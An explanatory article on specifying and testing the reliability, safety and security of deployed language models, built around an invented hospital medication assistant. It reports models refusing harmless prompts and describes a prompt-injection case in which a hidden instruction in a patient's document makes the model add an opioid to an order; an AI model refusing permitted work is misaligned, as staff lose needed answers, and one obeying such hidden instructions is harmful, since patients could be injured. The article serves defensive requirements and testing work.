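# Trustworthiness of deployed language models: setting and testing requirements for reliability, safety and security

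## What trustworthiness means for a deployed language model

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Hospitals and banks now build these models into products that answer questions, draft documents and change records. Before a product goes into use, somebody has to decide whether it is good enough for the job. A product's trustworthiness is its ability to meet the expectations of the people with a stake in it, in a way they can verify. Quality assurance means specifying what the product must do, testing whether it does, and keeping evidence of the result.

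Engineers set and tested requirements for the reliability, safety and security of telephone exchanges and air traffic control long before language models existed. Doing the same for language models is harder, partly because of how they produce text.

### Why the same request can yield different answers

A model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and software picks one and adds it to the text. The pick is normally random, weighted by those probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, and in theory the same request then produces the same output, according to *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025).

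A language model can give different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, reports sending one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and on a shared server the order depends on how many requests the machine is handling together. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many requests other people are sending. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the effect is negligible for tokens with a probability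 near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8, where the choice of token is less certain.

Engineers can remove this source of variation by fixing the order of the additions. When the Thinking Machines researchers did this, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The fix makes models run more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a program for running models on servers. Customers of a commercial model may not have the choice. On Claude 5 Sonnet, the service ignores any temperature the customer sets, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

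When a model's answers vary, one right answer to a question does not establish that the next answer to the same question will be right, so claims about the model have to be claims about rates. Consistency does not establish correctness either, because a model that never varies can be wrong in the same way every time.

### Judging the system and not the model alone

Suppose a hospital runs an assistant that answers 2,000 medication questions a day from its doctors and nurses. The assistant takes its answers from the hospital's drug list. It also drafts medication orders, which a pharmacist must approve before they take effect.

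The deployed system that nurses and patients encounter includes the language model, the hospital's instructions for it, its connections to the drug list and ordering software, the filters around it, and the assigned pharmacist. A test score for the model alone therefore can't establish whether the system is safe. An excellent model will give wrong doses if it uses last year's drug list, and an attentive pharmacist may catch every harmful error that a mediocre model makes.

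The model can also change while the rest of the system stays the same, and the hospital's earlier results then describe a system it no longer runs. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a page for developers, lists differences from the previous version that appear "without any code change". By default, the new model works at medium effort, where the old one worked at high. It also runs an additional safety classifier for biology, a separate check that can decline a request. Developers can arrange for a different model to answer requests that the first one declines. A medication question that tripped the classifier by mistake might therefore be refused, or answered by a model the hospital had never tried. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* advises developers to choose the effort level again using their own tests, rather than carry over a setting tuned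 for the older model.

### The definition and its two halves

The definition of trustworthiness given above, "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", comes from *Trustworthiness* (2022), a short vocabulary published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC and also known as ISO/IEC TS 5723. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Trustworthiness* (2026), an advisory group proposed nearly the same sentence in 2019, after taking an inventory of related standards work. By October 2026 the group's successor had brought a fuller standard on the concept, ISO/IEC 31303, to the draft stage. ISO and IEC apply the definition to products, services, technology, data and organisations, not just AI, so it covers a mixture of software, documents and staff.

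The stakeholders in the invented hospital include the nurse who asks, the pharmacist who signs, the managers accountable for the result, and the patient, who may not know that the assistant exists. Their expectations differ. The nurse wants an answer in seconds, while the pharmacist would accept more refusals in return for fewer bad drafts. ISO and IEC note that different characteristics apply in different contexts and that each needs verification, but they do not rank stakeholders' expectations. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (2025) also ties trustworthiness to a particular task and a particular user's needs, and contrasts a nuclear nonproliferation analyst with a curious student.

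Defining trustworthiness by expectations is awkward because people who expect little are easy to satisfy. Staff on a ward who were used to bad answers might call a bad assistant trustworthy. The remedy is to write the expectations down where others can challenge them, and to include those of people who never use the system but would suffer from its mistakes.

ISO and IEC explain that "verifiable" includes measurability and demonstrability by means of objective evidence. The statement "The assistant is accurate" contains no measurement and no evidence. Suppose instead that two pharmacists, working separately, compared 1,000 of last month's answers with the drug list, found three contradictions and filed their marked copies. A third person could then check their count against the copies. An assistant that never made a mistake would still not meet the definition if its hospital kept no records,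 because nobody could show that it met anyone's expectations.

### Trust is a different thing

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes trust as a psychological state, a willingness to delegate or to accept vulnerability, and trustworthiness as a set of system properties such as competence and reliability. Users' trust and a system's trustworthiness can each exist without the other. For example, a nurse may trust a poor assistant because it writes well, and a pharmacist may distrust a good one after a week of poor results from an earlier version.

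Overtrust exposes people to avoidable injuries, and undertrust deprives them of the benefits of a system that works, as *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) argues. The desirable state is calibrated trust, in which users' confidence matches what the system can and cannot do. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) adds a condition from older research on industrial automation, that trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness produces it. A user who relies on a good assistant because of its friendly tone has the right amount of trust for the wrong reason, and would keep relying on it if it got worse. Experimenters usually test whether trust is warranted in this sense by making a tool better or worse and measuring whether people's reliance changes with it.

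Some philosophers doubt that "trust" is the right word for an attitude towards a machine, and *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reports that the dispute is unresolved. Quality assurance can proceed without settling the question. A survey of satisfied users measures their trust, but it is weak evidence that the system is trustworthy.

### Reliability, safety, security and robustness

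ISO and IEC give fifteen example characteristics of trustworthiness, and other bodies have competing lists. Four of the fifteen come up in almost any decision to deploy a language model.

The standard gives two definitions of reliability. The one from cybersecurity is the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". The one from systems engineering is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval and under given conditions. The second is more useful because engineers can quantify it. The interval need not be in hours, and for a language model the natural unit is the task. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the probability that the model will complete a stated number of future tasks without failure, given the mix of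 inputs the system will meet in actual use (its operational profile). A failure is an output or action that breaks a stated requirement.

The amount of use matters a great deal. Suppose that the invented assistant gets each answer right with probability 0.999, and that its mistakes are independent of one another. The probability of a whole day without a wrong answer is then

0.999^2000 ≈ 0.135,

or about one day in seven. Accuracy, in the sense usual among AI researchers, is a narrower measure: the share of correct answers on a fixed set of questions, which may look nothing like the questions on the ward.

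A system is safe if, under defined conditions, it does not lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. It can therefore be unsafe even if nobody has been hurt. Safety also depends on the conditions, so an assistant that is safe while a pharmacist is on duty may not be safe overnight without one.

Security is resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts meant to cause harm. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues observe that researchers can study reliability and safety in a benign setting, where failures come from design flaws and bugs, whereas security work has to begin by describing who might attack and how.

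Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances. ISO and IEC adapted this definition from an earlier standard that used "any" instead of "a variety of". The change is sensible because nobody can test a system under every possible circumstance, but a tester can try specific ones, such as misspelt drug names and ward abbreviations.

### How the qualities come apart

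Three failures of the invented assistant show the differences.

A nurse asks which strengths of amoxicillin capsule the hospital stocks. The drug list has 250 mg and 500 mg, but the assistant mentions only 500 mg. The answer breaks the requirement to match the list, but the nurse only has to make a phone call as a result, so this is a reliability failure and not a more serious one.

A doctor then asks the assistant to draft a methotrexate order for a patient with rheumatoid arthritis. Patients with that disease take the drug once a week, and taking the same dose daily can kill them. The assistant drafts a daily dose, the pharmacist approves it at the end of a long shift, and the order reaches the ward. This is a safety failure even if a nurse catches the error before the patient takes the drug.

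The third case is a security failure. A patient brings in a medication list in which somebody has hidden an instruction for any AI system that reads it to add a strong opioid to the order. The model follows the instruction, which is called prompt injection, and the draft order looks plausible enough for the pharmacist to approve.

An assistant whose only fault was the methotrexate mistake, made once in 100,000 answers, would be very reliable by most standards. But at 2,000 answers a day it would make that mistake about every seven weeks, so it would be unsafe. A second assistant that responded to a third of all questions by advising the user to ask the pharmacist would be unreliable, because it often failed to do its job, but safe as long as a pharmacist was within reach. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe both combinations, and attribute the second to fail-safe design, in which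 a system may fail often but never catastrophically. A third assistant might answer honest users' questions for a year without a serious mistake, yet be compromised by the first doctored file it received. Its good record would not be evidence that it could resist such files, because honest users do not send them.

### Fault, error and failure

Much of this vocabulary comes from dependable computing, where a joint committee began work on common terms in 1980. In 2004, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues combined the field's terms with those of computer security in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They define dependability as the ability to deliver service that "can justifiably be trusted", and consider trustworthiness essentially equivalent to it in its goals. They define trust as accepted dependence, and allow that the acceptance may be unthinking. A pharmacist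 who approves the assistant's drafts unread has accepted dependence on it in this way.

Their best-known contribution is a chain of causes. A fault causes an error, which is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure occurs when the service the system delivers departs from correct service. Suppose the methotrexate entry in the invented drug list lacks the word "weekly". This fault can lie dormant for months. When a doctor asks for an order, the faulty entry leads to a draft with a daily dose, which is an error inside the deployed system. If the pharmacist corrects the draft, a component has failed but the system as a whole has not. If the pharmacist approves it, the error reaches the ward and becomes a failure. In the same scheme, an attack is a malicious fault from outside, and it can do harm only where the system already has a vulnerability, in this case the model's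 tendency to follow instructions it finds in a document.

Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against what the system is for, so a service can comply with its specification and still fail. The fault then lies in the specification. The invented hospital, for example, might require only that answers match the drug list. If the list gives standard doses and doesn't mention kidney failure, an assistant that quotes the standard dose to the doctor of a kidney patient has broken no stated requirement but has still put the patient in danger. Two people can agree on a count of broken requirements, but the count is only as good as the requirements, and Avižienis and colleagues warn that people may discover a missing one only from the consequences.

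## Choosing which qualities to require

A hospital that wants to avoid missing a requirement can start from a published list of qualities. Researchers, government agencies and standards bodies have produced many such lists, but they disagree about which qualities to include and what to call them.

### The main lists

Much later work builds on three lists of qualities from 2023 and 2024. *Trustworthy LLMs* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) divided trustworthiness into seven categories and 29 sub-categories, ranging from hallucination (a fluent statement that is false or unsupported by the sources given) to cultural insensitivity, and measured eight of the 29. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined OpenAI's GPT models from eight perspectives, three of which are kinds of robustness. *TrustLLM* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 600 papers, chose eight dimensions and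 tested 16 models on six of them. It discussed the other two, transparency and accountability, but did not benchmark them. Researchers still use the categories from these studies, although the models tested, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, have since been superseded.

The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives seven characteristics of trustworthy AI that an organisation can apply to any AI system. NIST presents validity and reliability as the base for the others, so privacy and fairness cannot make up for a system that doesn't work.

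Software engineers have worked with much shorter lists. *LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) tested a tool for detecting abnormal model behaviour from three perspectives: truthfulness, adversarial robustness (withstanding inputs altered to cause mistakes) and inputs that differ from the training data.

The lists published in 2025 and 2026 still differ. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of 144 workshop papers, combines the categories used by Wang's and Sun's teams and adds explainability. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that improve themselves, separates the safety of a model's behaviour from the security of the system and treats human control as its own category. Other lists are still narrow. *TRUSTVIS* (2025), a tool for scoring models, covers only safety and robustness, and *TrustLDM* (2026) covers safety,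 privacy and fairness.

| List | Made for | Qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | Checking whether models follow human intentions | Reliability; safety; fairness; resistance to misuse; explainability and reasoning; social norms; robustness |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | Testing GPT models | Toxicity; stereotype bias; robustness to adversarial inputs; robustness to unfamiliar inputs; robustness to misleading examples in the prompt; privacy; machine ethics; fairness |
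| NIST, 2023 | Managing the risks of any AI system | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Song and colleagues, 2023 | Detecting abnormal behaviour | Truthfulness; adversarial robustness; unfamiliar inputs |
| Sun and colleagues, 2024 | Comparing models | Truthfulness; safety; fairness; robustness; privacy; machine ethics; transparency and accountability (both untested) |
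| *From Interpretability to Control*, 2026 | Sorting research papers | Fairness and bias; robustness; privacy; machine ethics and safety; truthfulness; explainability |
| *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, 2026 | Surveying self-improving systems | Validity, reliability, robustness and truthfulness; behavioural safety and value alignment; fairness; privacy and data governance; system security; interpretability; human control; accountability |

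### Why the lists differ

The lists differ partly because they have different purposes. A benchmark needs qualities that testers can score over thousands of answers, and a company's accountability can't be scored that way. NIST could include accountability because it was writing for organisations, which can be asked who is responsible for a system.

Some of the disagreement is only about how to classify problems. Wang and colleagues treat toxicity, meaning insulting or hateful text, as a separate category. Liu and colleagues put it under social norms, and *From Interpretability to Control* puts it under fairness, because toxic text may harm marginalised groups most. Liu and colleagues also count privacy violations as a safety problem, while most others list privacy separately. These differences don't matter to a hospital as long as somebody tests for each problem, but they do matter to anyone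 comparing scores, since two "safety" results may cover different failures.

A more serious question is whether to require usefulness. Sun and colleagues deliberately keep a model's usefulness separate from its trustworthiness. *Can We Trust AI Agents?* (2024) lists seven metrics for HELM, an older evaluation scheme, including accuracy and efficiency. A list without usefulness could make an assistant that refused every question look excellent, because the assistant would never state a falsehood or reveal a patient's diagnosis.

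Test questions become outdated faster than the categories they cover. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces fixed question sets with a platform that generates new test cases and varies their wording and context. The paper is a successor to *TrustLLM* by many of the same researchers.

### Eighteen definitions and a charge of "ethics washing"

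Siqueira de Cerqueira, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models*, tried to establish how far the disagreement goes. On 21 February 2025 they searched the Web of Science, a database of scholarly publications, for work that mentioned language models or generative AI together with trust or ethics. They found 2,006 publications, including 3 from 2019 and 1,434 from 2024. They then manually reviewed the 68 papers with a word beginning "trust" in the abstract. Eighteen defined trust or trustworthiness, some only by implication. They excluded the other 50 because they couldn't access the text or the paper had a different focus.

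Six of the 18 definitions draw on a 1995 model of trust between people in organisations, whose three parts are ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is easy enough to apply to software, but benevolence isn't, and one paper in the sample warns that applying it to technology treats a machine as a person. Several of the 18 define trust, which is the user's attitude, rather than trustworthiness. The figure of 18 therefore overstates how much researchers disagree about what makes a system good.

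The study's ranking of terms deserves even less weight. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues report that they counted the synonyms in their table of definitions and found transparency 12 times and explainability and reliability 9 times each. But transparency appears in the synonym column in only 5 of the table's 18 rows.

Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues argue that researchers have rebranded the older principles of AI ethics as trustworthiness, and that the supply of vague, non-binding lists invites "ethics washing", in which organisations adopt the language of ethics without real commitment and use it to resist legislation. They want common terms and binding law instead. Their evidence that lists have multiplied is good, even though their search left out preprints, where much of this research first appears. Their evidence for ethics washing is thin, because they studied papers and not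 the conduct of the organisations that use them. Still, a hospital could easily copy a list of eight qualities into a policy without changing how its wards operate.

### The quality model for AI systems

ISO/IEC 25010, a general model of software quality, divides broad characteristics such as reliability and security into narrower sub-characteristics. ISO/IEC 25059 (ISO/IEC, 2023) extends the model to AI, on the grounds that AI systems can replace human decisions, work from noisy data, give probabilistic results and adapt during operation.

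The 2023 edition added five sub-characteristics to the model of the product:

- User controllability is the degree to which a user can intervene appropriately and in time.
- Functional adaptability is the degree to which a system can learn from data or its own earlier actions and use the result in later predictions.
- Robustness is the degree to which it stays correct when circumstances change.
- Transparency is the degree to which stakeholders receive appropriate information about it.
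- Intervenability is the degree to which an operator can step in soon enough to prevent harm.

A second model covers the effects of a system in use. The edition added transparency to this model too, along with "societal and ethical risk mitigation", which includes fairness, privacy and accountability.

A system can have too much of a quality. ISO and IEC point out that high adaptability can make unhelpful outcomes more likely in some systems. The invented hospital might want an assistant that doesn't adapt at all, because one that learned from earlier orders could repeat the mistakes in them.

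The standard also notes, under functional correctness, that AI systems, particularly those using machine learning, "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". In a draft of that edition, ISO/IEC (2022) explained that developers expect such systems to have a certain error rate, so correct and incorrect results both need careful measurement. If a conventional program adds two doses wrongly, the supplier has a bug to fix, but a buyer who requires correct results from a language model has to decide in advance which errors are tolerable and how many.

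ISO and IEC offer little help with that decision. Their companion document, 25058 (ISO/IEC, 2024), gives guidance on evaluating each quality but no exact measurements or thresholds, because these vary from system to system. For robustness, it replaces the quality model's untestable "any circumstances" with normal operating conditions, which evaluators define and test across before they try rare events and attacks. ISO/IEC have approved work on a replacement that will include a set of quality measures.

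A second edition of the model itself is also being prepared, and the 2023 edition remains current until it is published. Members voted on the draft, ISO/IEC (2025), between 18 December 2025 and 12 March 2026. The draft adds environmental sustainability and a separate model for AI services. It also follows the latest general software model, in which safety is a separate characteristic with sub-characteristics such as fail-safe behaviour and hazard warning. The ISO/IEC page for the revision lists it at the close of voting, while arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a summary for software architects, describes it as a final draft, which is a later stage.

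### Should fairness and privacy be on the list?

Some evaluators require only reliability, safety and security, or even fewer qualities. The best argument for this is that trustworthiness, by definition, covers only what somebody can verify. Testers can count wrong doses in a model's answers, and they can plant hidden instructions in documents and count how many the model follows. They have no agreed way to measure fairness. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* notes that the right criterion for fairness depends on the task and context, and that neither high overall accuracy nor equal numbers across groups is enough to establish it. Two honest testers could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same answers. A requirement that no system can clearly fail protects nobody and takes up time that testers could spend looking for wrong doses.

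Those who want a longer list can appeal to the same definition, because it begins with stakeholders' expectations. Patients expect a hospital to keep their diagnoses private and to treat them as carefully as it treats others. An overall reliability figure can also hide a serious failure. Suppose that 5% of the invented assistant's questions concern children, and that it gets 10% of those wrong but only 0.5% of the rest. Its overall error rate is

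0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.005 = 0.00975,

or just under 1%. The assistant would meet a requirement of 99% accuracy while giving a wrong answer to one in ten questions about a child.

The claim that these qualities are hard to test is also only partly true. For privacy, *TrustLDM* has models play a database manager and asks them for private information in 500 test cases. This is much like a security test. For fairness, it has models predict from 200 census records, balanced by gender, whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The results measure fairness on that task, but they are weak evidence about how a model handles questions on drugs. Transparency and accountability are better checked by inspection than with test questions. For example, ISO/IEC ask for clear owners who are accountable for an AI system's expected benefits, and an auditor can check whether the hospital has named any.

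The longer list has the stronger case, because inspecting records is also a form of verification, and the absence of a quality that is hard to score may still hurt somebody. Some of these qualities are also legal duties. But the objection about testing is a reason to state each quality in a form that a tester can check. For example, a fairness requirement could call for comparing error rates for children and adults, since "the assistant must be fair" is too vague to test.

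### When qualities conflict

A longer list of required qualities brings more conflicts between them, and the most familiar is between refusing and helping. Sun and colleagues found that Llama 2 mistook harmless prompts for harmful ones and declined to answer them. Suppose that 20 of the invented assistant's 2,000 daily answers would contain a dangerous error, and that a more cautious setting makes it refuse 200 questions, including 15 of those 20. Staff lose 185 acceptable answers to avoid 15 dangerous ones. That may be worthwhile, but if each refusal takes a pharmacist five minutes to handle, the hospital needs almost 17 more hours of pharmacists' time every day. Without extra staff, the pharmacists will have less time to check draft orders, which will undo some of the safety gained by refusing.

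Security can conflict with following instructions. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy than GPT-3.5 on standard benchmarks but more vulnerable to prompts written to defeat its safeguards, possibly because it followed misleading instructions more precisely. Accountability can conflict with privacy, since the records that let a hospital trace a bad order also contain patients' details. Training a model for safety may reduce its ability to reason. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) discusses this loss, which researchers call the "safety tax."

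However, Sun and colleagues found that usefulness and trustworthiness generally rose together across their 16 models. Liu and colleagues found that models with more training to follow human intentions tended to do better overall, but the benefit varied by category. Evaluators therefore have to look at each category separately.

A single combined score prevents that. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) reports four scores and their average for several language models that engineers had made smaller by removing some of their internal connections. Two of them, which differ in the method of removal, have nearly the same average:

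| Model | Ethics | Privacy | Robustness | Fairness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured SparseGPT | 81.12% | 58.40% | 63.84% | 38.43% | 60.45% |
| 4:8 Wanda | 74.87% | 52.70% | 63.57% | 54.50% | 61.41% |

The Wanda model leads by one point, entirely because of its fairness score. Without the fairness column, the SparseGPT model leads by four points, 67.79% to 63.71%. The choice of which qualities to include therefore determines which model ranks first here. A buyer who sees only the average also can't tell that the Wanda model did worse on privacy.

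Users' ratings do not separate the qualities either. In *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues asked 752 people in the United Kingdom to rate the language model they mainly used on eight qualities adapted from those of Sun and colleagues. The answers formed a single dimension, so people who thought their model was truthful also tended to think it was private and fair.

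A safer way to choose between systems is to set a minimum for each quality, reject any system that misses one, and then choose among the rest by cost and convenience.

### From stakeholders to harms to qualities

The hospital can derive its own list by working from people to harms and from harms to qualities. It begins by naming everyone with a stake in the assistant, including patients who will never use it. For each of them it describes specific events that would do harm, and then asks which quality, if the assistant had it, would prevent the event. Starting from harms keeps out qualities that merely sound good, because each entry has to protect somebody from something. For the invented assistant, a first attempt might look like this:

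| Stakeholder | Harm | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Receives a daily dose of a weekly drug | Safety |
| Patient | Has a diagnosis revealed to staff who have no need to know it | Privacy |
| Child | Gets worse answers than an adult would | Fairness |
| Nurse | Loses time to a wrong or missing answer | Reliability |
| Nurse | Misspells a drug's name and gets advice about another drug | Robustness |
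| Pharmacist | Approves an order that a hidden instruction has altered | Security |
| Pharmacist | Cannot see which entry in the drug list a draft relies on | Transparency |
| Manager | Cannot find out who approved a harmful order | Accountability |

The next step is to compare the result with a published list, which is one of the uses that ISO and IEC intend for their quality model. The comparison reveals two qualities that the hospital missed when it thought about individual answers. One is availability, which the model treats as part of reliability. The hospital needs to decide what staff will do if the assistant stops working at night. The other is intervenability. The hospital needs to decide who can switch the assistant off when somebody discovers a mistake in the drug list.

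The hospital can leave out other published qualities. Liu and colleagues include resistance to propaganda and to leaking copyrighted text, but an internal tool that answers staff from a drug list offers little scope for either. The hospital should record why it omitted each quality, because the reason may stop applying. If it later opened the assistant to patients, for example, it would need to reconsider toxicity and the handling of distressed users.

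A model trained on medical text still needs a safety requirement. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) cites MedSafetyBench, a benchmark on which publicly available medical models often failed to meet medical safety standards.

The hospital then has to settle the conflicts, which it can often do by setting different requirements for different tasks. The assistant should answer questions about stock freely, but the hospital may accept many needless refusals for methotrexate and other drugs that are deadly at the wrong dose. To reconcile accountability with privacy, it can keep full records but limit who may read them. These decisions shift risk and work from one group to another, so nurses, pharmacists and a patient representative should help make them.

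## Writing requirements that can be tested

The invented hospital has a list of qualities, but nobody can test an entry such as "safety" as it stands. Suppose the hospital instead requires that at most 0.2% of the assistant's answers be wrong. A supplier could still meet that limit by testing only easy questions, counting an answer without a vital warning as correct, or checking only 100 answers and finding no mistakes. It could also keep citing the result after replacing the model.

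To close these gaps, the hospital has to state the task, the mix of inputs the assistant will receive, what counts as a failure and how severe each kind of failure is. It also has to set the highest acceptable failure rate, say how confident it must be that the true rate is below that limit, and list the changes that would make the test result no longer valid.

### The operational profile

The operational profile is a probability distribution that gives the relative frequency of each kind of input in actual use. Suppose that 80% of requests to the assistant are about stock, 15% are about doses and 5% are for draft orders, and that it fails on 0.05% of the stock questions, 0.4% of the dose questions and 1% of the drafts. Its overall failure rate is

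0.80 × 0.0005 + 0.15 × 0.004 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0015,

or 0.15%, which is within the limit. A test with equal numbers of each kind of request would give 0.48%, and the hospital would reject an acceptable system. The opposite mistake is also possible. If drafts later grew to 50% of requests, with 40% about stock and 10% about doses, the failure rate would rise to 0.56% even though nobody had touched the assistant.

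Before launch, the hospital can estimate the profile from the questions staff now ask pharmacists, but they may ask different things once they have a faster tool. In their guidance on evaluating AI systems, ISO/IEC ask for test data that represent actual operating conditions, and suggest field trials where those conditions may differ from the test environment.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues warn that an "input" may be a whole sequence of interactions, because earlier messages can affect later answers. Their statistical method assumes that every task starts in a fresh session. That assumption fails for agents, which are language models that act through tools over several steps, so testers need to sample whole tasks rather than single messages.

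### Finding the failures that matter

Safety engineers look for dangerous failures by hazard analysis. In one of the two common methods, failure-mode and effects analysis, they take each part of the system in turn and list how it could fail, what would follow, and whether anything would catch the failure. For example, the assistant's connection to the drug list might time out, and the model might then give a dose from its training data. This suggests requiring the assistant to refuse dose questions whenever it can't reach the list.

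Some accidents happen even though every part works as designed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to identify how such accidents could happen. Analysts start from the losses they want to prevent, such as a patient's death, and map who or what controls each process. For every control action, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller omits it, takes it in the wrong circumstances, starts it too early or too late, or stops it too early or too late.

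The question about timing also applies to the pharmacist's approval. The assistant drafts a dose that suits the latest kidney test on file, and the pharmacist approves it. An hour later, a new result shows that the patient's kidneys are failing, but the order stays in place. Neither the model nor the pharmacist made a mistake. The missing requirement is that the ordering software must return an approved order for review when a relevant test result changes.

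The analysts then grade each failure by severity. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) uses four levels, informed by an American index of medication errors. The lowest level covers departures from procedure with no plausible effect on a patient. The second covers errors that reach the patient but need at most monitoring, and the third covers temporary harm that needs treatment. The highest covers permanent harm, death and the need for life-sustaining treatment. A dose of potassium or magnesium that is ten times too high belongs to the highest level, and one that is ten times too low belongs to the third. Ghafouri assigned the levels by rule, without review by clinicians. A hospital should have clinicians review the levels it assigns.

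### Why an average hides severe failures

Engineers commonly calculate risk as probability times severity. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, do this for agents by giving violations of a rule a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to severity. Suppose that two assistants each draft 10,000 orders. One makes 100 minor mistakes and the other makes 25 that could kill. Their risks are

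0.0100 × 0.25 = 0.0025 and 0.0025 × 1 = 0.0025.

The two assistants have equal scores, but any hospital would prefer the one that makes fewer deadly mistakes. Giving deadly mistakes more weight would make the scores differ, but a supplier could still offset a few more deadly mistakes by removing enough trivial ones. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint and leave it out of their overall reliability score because averaging would obscure rare catastrophes. The hospital can likewise set a separate limit for the most severe failures.

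### Three requirements for the hospital

The invented hospital might write these requirements:

| | Reliability | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer staff questions from the drug list | Draft orders for a pharmacist to approve | Read documents that patients bring in |
| Inputs | The mix of questions in the last three months' logs | The mix of order requests in the same logs | Documents altered by an attacker who has no access to hospital systems |
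| Failure | An answer contradicts the list, omits something the question asked for, or needlessly refuses (except on high-risk drugs) | A draft could cause permanent harm or death if staff followed it | The assistant obeys an instruction hidden in a document |
| Severity | Mostly lost time; dangerous answers also have their own limit | Highest level | Highest level, since the instruction could alter an order |
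| Highest acceptable rate | 2 in 1,000 answers | 1 in 10,000 drafts | No success in ten working days of attempts by an outside team |
| Confidence | 95% | 99% | No percentage; the team's skill, time and access take its place |
| Lapses if | The model, its instructions or the drug-list software changes, or the mix of questions shifts markedly | Any of these happens, or pharmacists stop checking every draft | The system changes, the assistant gains a new tool or source of documents, or a new kind of attack appears |

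The security requirement doesn't set an allowed failure rate because attackers choose their inputs. If one document in a million works as an attack, an attacker who finds it can use it every time. For the safety requirement, testers may want to include extra cases involving children and high-risk drugs, but they must then weight the results by how often such cases occur in real use before comparing them with the limit.

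### Stricter limits where nobody checks

The limit of 1 in 10,000 drafts depends on pharmacists checking them. With 100 drafts a day, an assistant exactly at the limit would produce a dangerous one every 100 days. If pharmacists stop 19 out of 20 of these, one reaches a ward about every five and a half years. Without their check, the hospital would have to tighten the limit to 1 in 200,000 drafts to keep patients equally safe.

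Rabanser and colleagues recommend on similar grounds that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. They argue that an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks but fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful with a person checking its work and unacceptable without one. The hospital also has to measure what share of dangerous drafts its pharmacists catch, rather than assume it is 95%, because people who see one dangerous draft in three months may stop looking for them.

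Autonomy need not be the same for every action. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu et al., 2025) analysed agents' attempts at customer-service tasks and separated actions that change a record from those that only look something up. For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, each extra or missing change to a record cut the odds of success by 96%, while each extra or missing look-up cut them by 19%. Part of this difference arises because the test grades agents largely on the final state of the records. Only 14–18% of the steps changed anything, so requiring a person to confirm every change would leave most steps uninterrupted. In the hospital, the assistant could search the drug list freely but could not place an order without a person's confirmation.

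### When nobody can write down the right answer

If a nurse asks whether a patient can take ibuprofen with her other medicines, many answers would be acceptable, and nobody can list in advance everything a good one must contain. But the hospital can state conditions that every acceptable answer must meet, such as never recommending more than the maximum dose in the drug list. An answer could meet all of these conditions and still be bad, perhaps because it lists the one important warning after ten trivial ones.

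Testers can find some errors without knowing the right answer. In metamorphic testing, one of the techniques that ISO/IEC list, they check whether the answers to related questions have the expected relationship. For example, asking for a drug's maximum dose by its brand name and by its generic name should produce the same number. This catches contradictions, but an assistant that gave the same wrong dose both times would pass.

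For questions of judgement, ISO/IEC suggest panels of experts, but experts disagree too. In *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a test of nutrition advice, three raters scored the same 50 answers for clinical safety from 1 to 5. Their average scores were 2.94, 3.88 and 4.66. A failure rate based on the strictest rater's scores would be very different from one based on the most lenient rater's. Before the hospital sets a limit, it should therefore have two pharmacists separately apply its definition of failure to the same answers, and rewrite the definition until they mostly agree.

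### Answer keys, programs, experts and judge models

A test oracle is whatever determines whether an output is a failure. It may be an answer key, a program that applies rules, an expert, or another language model, called a judge model. Experts can assess almost any answer but are slow and expensive. The other three are cheap enough to use on thousands of outputs.

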